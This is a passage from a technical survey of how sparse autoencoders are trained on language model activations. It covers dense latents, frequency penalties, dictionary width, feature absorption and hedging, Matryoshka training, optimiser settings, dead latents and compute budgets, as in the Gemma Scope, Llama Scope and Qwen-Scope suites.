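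In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% lie partly in directions that barely affect the scores of individual tokens. One pair of these latents closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the pair's directions changed that uncertainty, and freezing the final normalisation step reduced the effect. These directions thus seem to adjust the model's confidence by changing how strongly normalisation scales everything else. Other latents in the same group had almost no effect.

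The strangest latents are in the middle layers, where a latent's meaning seems to depend on the text. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered the model towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which of the two topics the continuation was closer to. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judgement was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the second model was given examples from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other documents. This supports the idea that the latents mark whichever topic is current, although they might still represent some general property that nobody has identified.

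The team explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They used one width and one sparsity setting per layer for most of this work, and they suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Even when dense latents carry a real signal, the individual latent may not be the right unit of analysis. A workshop abstract, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same dense region but divide it into different latents.

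### Removing them with a frequency penalty

To the usual L0 penalty, Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Their penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right),$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens costs $3\lambda$, while 500 latents that fire on 0.1% each cost about $0.5\lambda$ together. The linear term is necessary because a purely squared penalty charges too little for rare latents. Training would then push all the frequencies towards the average and leave few rare latents.

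On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated dense latents and barely changed how often the others fired. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Frequency-weighted interpretability stayed the same or improved.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless doubted that this was progress, because an SAE can reduce the penalty by splitting one dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Replacing a latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten that fire on 5% each lowers the penalty from $3\lambda$ to $0.75\lambda$, although the total number of activations is the same. A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the method. If dense latents are the axes of a region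 that the model uses constantly, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's real features. Sun and colleagues, who include Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a co-author of the DeepMind update, also criticise such penalties as ad hoc.

Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a secondary penalty on latents that fire often, alongside the L0 target. With an aggressive setting of this penalty, no latent in the residual-stream SAEs that McDougall and colleagues examined fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They did not report how much this reduced reconstruction quality, or what happened to the signals that dense latents had carried.

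If Gemma 3 represents position and confidence as Gemma 2 does, those signals must now be either spread over several latents that fire less often or missing from the SAEs' reconstructions. In the skip transcoders, the extra matrix can also carry them, because it acts on every token without using any latents. Sun and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a similar route by reserving part of the SAE for dense directions instead of penalising them.

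## Choosing how many latents the dictionary has

A wider dictionary can represent more concepts, but the loss doesn't require the extra latents to represent new ones. They can also represent finer versions or combinations of concepts that a narrower dictionary already had.

### The widths in each suite

Lieberum and colleagues trained narrow dictionaries with 16,384 latents at every layer of Gemma 2. In the residual stream, this is an expansion factor of 7.1 for the 2B model and 4.6 for the 9B model. The wide dictionaries have 65,536 latents for the 2B model, a factor of about 28, and 131,072 for the 9B model, a factor of about 37.

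The team also trained residual-stream SAEs at every power of two from $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$ (16,384 to 524,288 latents) at one middle layer of each model, layer 12 of the 2B and layer 20 of the 9B. These SAEs share the same penalty coefficients so that researchers can study how dictionaries of different widths relate to one another. The million-latent SAEs, at three layers of each model, are not part of this series because the team trained them with a different range of coefficients.

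Llama Scope's two widths correspond to expansion factors of 8 and 32. *Qwen-Scope* uses a factor of 16 for all seven models and adds a factor of 64 for the two mixture-of-experts models to capture finer-grained features. For those two models, the narrow dictionaries have $K = 50$ and the wide ones have $K = 100$, so any comparison between them varies both width and sparsity.

Gemma Scope 2 uses the same two standard widths, 16K and 256K, for every size of Gemma 3, so its expansion factors are several times larger for the smallest model than for the largest.

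### What more latents improve

At a given L0, wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Lieberum and colleagues found this across the series of widths they trained, and He and colleagues found it at every Llama Scope training position, in both explained variance and delta loss.

The gains from adding latents shrink as the dictionary grows. The clearest figures are in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. From 3,072 to 98,304 latents, the mean squared error fell from 1.89 to 1.14 while L0 stayed between 42 and 44. The first of the five doublings in that range cut the error by 14% and the last by 6%. Each SAE was trained on the same 300 million tokens, so the widest ones may also have been less fully trained.

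In Gemma Scope, going from 16K to 32K latents at layer 12 of the 2B model cut the error by about 8%, from 1.72 to 1.59, with a slightly lower L0. But the 32K SAEs were trained on twice as many tokens, so some of this improvement may come from longer training.

Both 2024 teams also found that latents in wider dictionaries fire less often. If L0 stays the same, the average firing frequency has to fall, because it equals L0 divided by the width. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and on 0.01% in one of 524,288. This would happen whether the new latents represented new concepts or fragments of old ones.

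Rarely firing latents make wide dictionaries harder to check. Llama Scope counts a latent as inactive if it never fires in 100,000 tokens. It treats about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory and allows more in larger SAEs. A latent that fires once in 200,000 tokens would probably count as inactive in that test, even if it works perfectly.

### Feature splitting and the Brexit latent

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

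Splitting can be harmless. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and a user who wants both kinds of token can add the two latents together. But splitting uses up latents without extending what the dictionary covers, so Lieberum and colleagues warn that the widest SAE may not be the best for every task.

Llama Scope (He et al.) concludes from an example at layer 15 that wider SAEs can learn entirely new features, rather than only recombining those in narrow ones. The researchers started with a latent in the narrow SAE that fires on historical events harmful to humanity, then collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions: 24 from the wide SAE, six from the narrow one and six from a narrow SAE of the older ReLU design. GPT-4o described what each latent fired on. The wide SAE had one that fired only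 on Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrow SAEs was a general one for historical movements.

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. It concerns one latent, from one cluster that the team chose by hand. Splitting would also produce a general latent in the narrow dictionary and a related, more specific one in the wide dictionary. And the narrow SAE might represent Brexit with several latents together, such as ones for British politics, referendums and the European Union. The team could have tested this possibility by checking whether the narrow SAE reconstructs text about Brexit unusually badly, or whether adding the Brexit latent reduces its error.

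### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues ran that kind of test on a large scale, with a method they call SAE stitching. They add a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one and measure the narrow SAE's reconstruction error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, because it adds information the narrow SAE lacked, and a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because it repeats information the narrow SAE already represents.

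A simple case shows why repetition raises the error. Suppose the wide SAE's latent writes a unit vector $u$, and the narrow SAE already reconstructs a part of $u$ that makes up a fraction $q$ of its squared length. The narrow SAE's squared error is $1 - q$. Once the wide SAE's latent is added to the narrow SAE, the reconstruction contains all of $u$ plus a second copy of that part, so the squared error is $q$. The new latent therefore helps only if $q$ is below one half. If a single latent in the narrow SAE covers that part, $q$ is the square of the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions, so the new latent helps only if that similarity is below about 0.71.

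Leask and colleagues found nearly the same value in practice. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much compute, so they classified the wider SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrow SAE. They set the boundary at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the 16K and 32K Gemma Scope SAEs. The Gemma Scope boundary may be lower because several latents in the narrow SAE each cover part of a latent in the wider one.

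When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider SAE's latents (43%) fell below the boundary. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure" and had no close match in the narrow SAE. Adding all 657 to the narrow SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The team could then replace groups of the narrow SAE's original latents with their counterparts from the wider SAE, which usually lowered L0. By alternating the two steps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

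About 94% of the latents in two SAEs of the same width matched at the 0.7 threshold, so only around 6% would look novel without any difference in width. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 879 latents in the wider SAE repeated information from the narrow one and the other 657 were novel, so most of the added capacity went to new information. This is much stronger evidence than the Brexit latent that wider SAEs find new features.

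### Whether latents are basic units

Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find a language model's canonical units, a unique and complete set of atomic (indivisible) units. Novel latents in wider SAEs show that narrow SAEs are incomplete, but Leask and colleagues argue that the latents of wide SAEs are often not atomic.

Their example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one active latent to describe the same object. The sparsity objective therefore favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information and has no latent for blue alone.

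To look for such combinations, the team trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, with an average of four active for each direction. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

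The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these shared parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A readable breakdown also doesn't prove that the language model uses the parts separately. The directions for "Einstein" and "scientist" might overlap only because the two concepts have similar effects on the next word.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width suits every task and advise trying several on the task at hand. In their tests on eight datasets, the width at which a single latent best detected a labelled concept varied between datasets. Wider SAEs were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. The study covered two language models and did not include SAEs of the size that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained.

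### How absorption leaves holes in a latent

Splitting causes more trouble when the general latent remains but stops firing on some of its cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Because the right answer is always known, they could check exactly where a latent should fire.

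In the 16K Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with "S". It fires on most of them but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of the word "short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of that for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the "S" direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally does.

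To check that the language model uses the "S" direction in latent 1085, the team removed the latent on the token "short". This reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they first took the "S" direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

The sparsity objective rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the feature "is the word *short*", both perpendicular unit vectors. Every token with $f_2$ also has $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with encoder directions $w_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$:

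$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

Here $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On another word that starts with "S", the activation is $f_1$. The first latent takes the value 1, the second is silent, and the reconstruction is perfect. On "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The first latent takes the value $1 - \delta$ and the second takes 1, which gives

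$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the L1 penalty on this token is proportional to $2 - \delta$. Training can therefore lower the loss by increasing $\delta$ until the first latent no longer fires on "short". This calculation assumes that $d_2$ can grow longer than 1. If the SAE keeps its decoder columns at unit length, the sum of the activations at full absorption is about 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the 2 without absorption.

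Measuring sparsity by the number of active latents gives a similar incentive, because full absorption reduces the count from two to one. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a place for another latent. The proof does not carry over directly to Gemma Scope, where the sparsity penalty adjusts the thresholds but not the encoder or decoder. However, the "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE.

Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. In an experiment on artificial data, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, but the general latent still fired at only 0.67 of its normal strength when both features were present.

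### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by comparing SAE latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the same activations with labelled examples. For each letter, they:

1. found the latent, or the few split latents, that best detected the letter;
2. collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent;
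3. removed the other latents in turn to find which one most affected the model's answer;
4. counted the token as absorbed if that latent's direction overlapped with the probe's and its effect clearly exceeded the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent still fires weakly. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to a later token. The team chose the cut-offs by inspecting the data.

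In Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs, absorption was more common with 65K latents than with 16K and at lower L0, but showed no clear pattern by layer. The team also found absorption in ReLU SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model, so JumpReLU is not the cause.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes latents less precise. At a low L0, the first-letter latents missed many tokens but were usually right when they fired. They caught more tokens at a high L0 but also fired on wrong ones. No SAE matched the linear probe. On a score that combines both kinds of error, the latents did best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later recommended a much higher L0 of around 200 for the same model, on other grounds.

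Absorption may be unusually common for first letters, because every common word can have its own latent, and each such latent implies a particular first letter. The rates may be different for concepts such as deception, where the special cases are less clear-cut. But a deception latent that failed to fire on some cases in the same way would be a serious problem. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading its strongest examples, and they could not tell from those that it misses other cases.

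### Matryoshka training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that absorption has a price. They number the latents and choose several nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

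$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The SAE also needs a sparsity rule, such as the BatchTopK limit that the team used on Gemma 2 2B. Early latents contribute to every reconstruction, while later latents contribute only to the reconstructions that use more latents. General concepts, which are useful on many tokens, therefore tend to come early in the order.

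The two features from the spelling example show the effect. Suppose the nested sizes are 1 and 2, latent 1 detects "starts with S", latent 2 detects "short", and each active latent costs $\lambda$. On the token "short", the losses are:

| Arrangement | Error with latent 1 only | Error with both latents | Active latents | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 | 2 | $2\lambda$ | $1 + 2\lambda$ |
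| Full absorption | 2 | 0 | 1 | $\lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |

The ordinary loss is lower with absorption at any positive $\lambda$. The Matryoshka loss is lower with separate latents unless $\lambda$ is above 1, at which point an active latent would add as much to the loss as leaving out a whole feature. Latent 1 has to keep firing on "short" because the smaller dictionary has no other way to represent the "S".

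In a test on artificial data with a known tree of features, an ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing when more specific ones fired, while a Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions than other designs, and were better at detecting and removing labelled concepts. The Matryoshka SAEs' results mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse.

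Matryoshka SAEs have somewhat higher reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs at the same L0, since their early latents cannot specialise as freely. A comparison based only on fidelity and sparsity would therefore rank them lower. They also take modestly longer to train, depending on the number of nested sizes.

The method reduces absorption without eliminating it. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs scored 90.8 at an L0 of 20, 97.4 at 40 and 99.2 at 160, where a higher score means less absorption. Absorption was still worse at low L0, even though these dictionaries are much narrower than those in the open suites.

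Their remedy changes the training text instead of the loss. They replace 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before the text enters the language model, which breaks up words that usually occur together. This raised the score to 94.6 at an L0 of 20 and 98.8 at 40, but lowered it slightly at 80 and 160. On the smaller Pythia 160M, it helped at all four L0 settings.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss in Matryoshka training keeps early latents general but does not ensure that runs with different random seeds or sparsity levels learn the same ones.

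### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Choosing a narrow dictionary to avoid absorption can cause a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents mix several features together. A low L0 can cause similar mixing, but by limiting how many latents may fire rather than how many exist.

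Take the same two features, but give the SAE only one latent. Suppose that $f_1$ appears alone on 20% of tokens and together with $f_2$ on 5%. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ misses $f_2$ on that 5%, so its average squared error is 0.05. If the latent tilts towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$ and always fires at the best strength, the average error is

$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

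This is lowest, at 0.038, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The latent then contains about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$, the proportion that Chanin and colleagues found when they trained an SAE on such data. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same tokens as the correct one. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of $f_2$ instead.

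| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The sparsity objective | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship needed | One feature is a special case of another | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect | Encoder and decoder change differently | Encoder and decoder change alike |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

To detect hedging in a language model, where the true features are unknown, the team trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The team therefore measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions.

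Tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B covered widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but it did not reach zero at any width. It was also greater in BatchTopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The decline with width may be partly an artefact, because the score is an average over all the old latents, and 64 new features can affect a much larger share of 128 latents than of 65,536.

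Matryoshka training makes hedging worse because its inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs. In the two-latent example, the loss for the smaller dictionary tilts latent 1 towards "short". Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting each level's weight in the loss gave cleaner latents but left some absorption and hedging.

### Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues do not report the sizes of the nested dictionaries or the loss weight of each level, so users cannot tell how much hedging to expect.

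The report by McDougall and colleagues does not test absorption either. They examine the effect of the nested loss only by measuring how often latents fire in Gemma 3 1B. Early latents fired much more often than late ones, as expected, though not in strict order. This shows that the loss affected how the dictionary is organised, but a latent that fires often can still fail to fire on some inputs where it should. They list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

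The suite's frequency penalty may work against the nested loss, because Matryoshka training encourages broad latents that fire often and the penalty discourages them. At its aggressive setting, the penalty kept every latent from firing on more than 10% of tokens. Under that limit, a concept that appears in more than 10% of tokens, such as "noun", cannot have a single latent that fires on every case.

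The 256K dictionaries with a target L0 of 10 are the most likely to show absorption, because they are both wide and very sparse. Running a first-letter test on them and on ordinary SAEs of the same width and sparsity would show how much the nested loss reduces absorption.

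## Setting the optimiser, the token count and the compute

A wide dictionary is useful only if its latents become active during training. Whether they do depends on the optimiser, the first few thousand steps and the amount of training text. The amount of text also largely determines how much compute is needed.

### Learning rate and momentum

Both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope use Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. For each weight $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square:

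$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

(This leaves out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ cancels the gradient's scale, so the learning rate $\eta$ roughly sets how far a weight moves in one step.

The table adds the settings from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark whose builders trained many SAE designs under identical conditions.

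| Setting | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $\beta_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Not stated |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 4,096 | Not stated | 2,048 |
| Learning-rate decay | None described | None described | At the end of training | Last 20% of training |
| Introduction of sparsity | Penalty rises over 10,000 steps | Penalty rises over 50,000 steps | $K$ falls over the first 10% of steps | Penalty rises over 5,000 steps |

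Llama Scope's learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-4}$ is about 11 times Gemma Scope's $7 \times 10^{-5}$. A decoder column of unit length with 3,584 entries, the size of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, has entries of about 0.017. A step the size of the learning rate changes such an entry by nearly 5% at Llama Scope's rate and by 0.4% at Gemma Scope's. The best rate depends on the batch size, among other things, so this difference doesn't make either rate wrong. Lieberum and colleagues give no reason for Gemma Scope's learning rate or $\beta_1$, and McDougall and colleagues kept both for Gemma 3.

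With $\beta_1 = 0$, Adam uses only the current gradient. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it applies 10% of a gradient immediately, 9% at the next step, 8.1% at the one after, and so on. This averaging reduces noise, but it is less suited to latents that fire rarely. If a latent fires in one batch and then does not fire for the next 50, its weights keep moving for many steps in response to that one batch. With $\beta_1 = 0$, they move only at steps where the latent fires.

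The Fudan group has used both values of $\beta_1$. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), the group's earlier work on GPT-2 Small, set it to 0. Sam Stevens reports in notes on training SAEs that people discuss Adam's two averaging constants without clear consensus.

All three suites raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Gemma Scope raises it from 10% to 100% of its full value over the first 1,000 steps. Llama Scope also lowers the rate at the end, which helps the weights converge instead of fluctuating around a good solution. According to Stevens, Anthropic reduces the rate to zero over the last 20% of training, while OpenAI used no decay.

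Gemma Scope resets every decoder column to unit length after each training step. The training code therefore removes the part of the gradient that points along the column before passing it to Adam. That part could only change the column's length, which the reset would undo, but it would still distort Adam's running averages.

### Why latents die

A latent that doesn't fire on a token gets no gradient from that token's reconstruction error. If it stops firing altogether, its weights stop changing, and since the language model's activations don't change either, it is unlikely to fire again. A suite can waste much of its compute on such latents.

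The danger is greatest at the start of training, when the directions are random. In Gemma Scope's scaling, the pre-activations of a new latent on Gemma 2 9B are typically around 0.017 in size. Such a latent can reduce squared error by only about $0.017^2$, or 0.0003, which is less than a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$. A full-strength penalty would therefore raise the latent's threshold before the latent had learned anything.

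Gemma Scope therefore starts with no penalty and increases it steadily to $\lambda$ over 10,000 steps. The thresholds start at 0.001, so by the same estimate nearly half of the latents fire on each token at first, or about 62,000 in a dictionary of 131,072. They learn useful directions while the penalty for firing is small. The warm-up takes up about 0.5% of an 8-billion-token run. McDougall and colleagues made it five times as long for Gemma Scope 2, when they also switched to a quadratic penalty, but they didn't explain why they lengthened it.

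Llama Scope gets a similar effect by starting with $K = 4{,}096$ and reducing it to 50. In an illustrative batch of 4,096 tokens with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the average latent fires on 128 tokens when $K$ is 4,096 and on fewer than two when $K$ is 50. The high starting value gives nearly every latent some training before only 50 can fire on each token.

The Qwen Team relies on an auxiliary loss that OpenAI introduced for its GPT-4 SAEs. At each step, the training code takes the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks a group of currently dead latents to reconstruct it. If $\hat{e}$ is their attempt, the full loss is

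$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

The second term gives dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live ones miss. It works throughout training, so it can revive a latent that died late, whereas a warm-up only protects latents early on. *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost all the released SAEs finished with a negligible number of dead latents, but it doesn't compare runs with and without the auxiliary loss, so the loss's contribution is unknown.

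### Where the directions start

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope also initialised each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, so every latent initially detects the direction it writes. *SAEBench* found this important for avoiding dead latents.

He and colleagues say that it also gives a near-zero reconstruction loss at the start, but this depends on the length of the columns. With $M$ random columns of unit length and activations of $n$ entries, about half the latents fire and the reconstruction averages $M/2n$ times the activation. For 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, the reconstruction is about 18 times too long. The settings file for one of Llama Scope's wide SAEs, in a copy hosted on GitCode (2024), lists an initial column length of 0.5. With that length and a starting $K$ of 4,096, the estimated reconstruction is 1.3 times the right length, plus some noise.

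These precautions did not work equally well at every site. He and colleagues had described dead latents as rarely a problem in Llama Scope, but the group later found many of them in the attention SAEs. In the follow-up, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, counted a latent as dead if it never fired in 10 million tokens. They then compared the counts with the effective rank of the activations, which measures how many directions the activations make substantial use of. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the sum of all singular values,

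$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Activations spread equally over 1,000 directions have an effective rank of 1,000. In Llama 3.1 8B and several other models, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The Llama Scope SAEs with many dead latents were those trained on low-rank activations, namely the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers.

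Wang and colleagues explain that random starting directions point partly into regions that the activations hardly use. They therefore project the initial decoder directions onto the most-used part of the space and copy the result into the encoder. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved reconstruction in tests with three random seeds per setting. For attention SAEs with a million latents, the dead share fell from 87% to below 1%, but that result also required SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only the weights that receive a gradient at that step, so the new starting directions don't account for the whole improvement. SparseAdam's contribution also fits the argument for a $\beta_1$ of 0, since both keep inactive latents from drifting.

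Gemma Scope may have avoided part of this problem by accident, because it takes attention activations before the output matrix $W_O$. Wang and colleagues found that this matrix compresses the activations further.

### How many tokens each suite used

Gemma Scope trained its narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, its million-latent SAEs on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. The Qwen Team's technical report does not give a token count, but Alibaba Cloud's announcement says the team sampled 0.5 billion tokens from each model's pretraining data.

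The Llama Scope paper does not give the token count, batch size or total compute. The *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* page on the website Neuronpedia lists the training text and context length for one SAE, but not the token count. According to the settings file on GitCode, $K$ reached its final value after 78,125 steps. If that was the first 10% of training, as the paper describes, the whole run lasted about 781,250 steps.

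Converting Llama Scope's training steps into tokens requires guessing the batch size. OpenMOSS used 4,096 in its GPT-2 work, and the example in its training library, *Llamascopium*, uses the same number. Each Llama Scope SAE would have trained on 3.2 billion tokens at that batch size, or 1.6 billion at 2,048.

The number of tokens means little without the width, because at a given L0 the average latent in a wider SAE fires on fewer of them. The last column below estimates how many times the average latent fired during training, assuming an L0 of 50 throughout.

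| SAE | Latents | Tokens | Firings per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, narrow | 16,384 | 4 billion | 12 million |
| Gemma Scope, wide (9B) | 131,072 | 8 billion | 3.1 million |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 0.76 million |
| Llama Scope, wide | 131,072 | 3.2 billion (estimate) | 1.2 million |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B | 65,536 | 0.5 billion | 0.38 million |

Lieberum and colleagues trained wider SAEs on more tokens, but not in proportion to their width. Latents that rarely fire are most at risk of being undertrained, which averages across latents don't show. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would have 800 examples to learn from in 8 billion tokens, but only 50 in 0.5 billion.

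### How many tokens are enough

The most direct evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who compared latents trained on different amounts of data and also measured what the SAEs could do. They trained four designs, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens.

Reconstructions from autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens disturbed the language model's predictions only modestly more than those from autoencoders trained on 500 million, and at 25 million the difference was very small. Single latents identified labelled concepts about as well at every token budget. With more data, feature absorption often got worse, and automated interpretability scores rose in some cases and fell in others. But the latents were still far from stable at 50 million tokens.

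These results suggest that Qwen-Scope's 500 million tokens are plenty for reconstruction. They don't show what Gemma Scope gained from using 8 to 32 times as many, because the tests stopped at 500 million. Researchers have more reason to want a long training run if they plan to draw conclusions from a particular latent than if they only need accurate reconstructions.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracks scores during individual training runs. Reconstruction, automated interpretability and probing scores improved steadily until the end of training for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. But scores for changing a classifier's behaviour by removing 50 or more latents generally fell.

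The two studies may differ because a snapshot from early in a run has had fewer optimisation steps as well as fewer tokens. Ghosh and colleagues report that they held the number of steps fixed and used each activation only once, which implies much smaller batches at the smaller token budgets. If so, their results show that an SAE can be trained on less data, but not that training can be stopped early.

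Their smaller training sets also save less compute than it might seem. To train on 5 million activations, they ran the language model on the full stream of text and kept 1% of the activations it produced. These activations are more varied than those from a short stretch of text, but the language model still has to process the full stream.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen and so favours unusual ones with large norms. It gave higher automated interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction, especially at small budgets. Random sampling is the safer choice for a general-purpose suite because it keeps common and rare activations in their natural proportions.

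### The compute for one SAE and for a suite

An SAE's cost follows almost entirely from its two weight matrices, which together hold $2nM$ weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for computing the output and four for the gradients. For a residual-stream SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 billion tokens, the estimate is

$$6 \times 2 \times 3{,}584 \times 131{,}072 \times 8 \times 10^9 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

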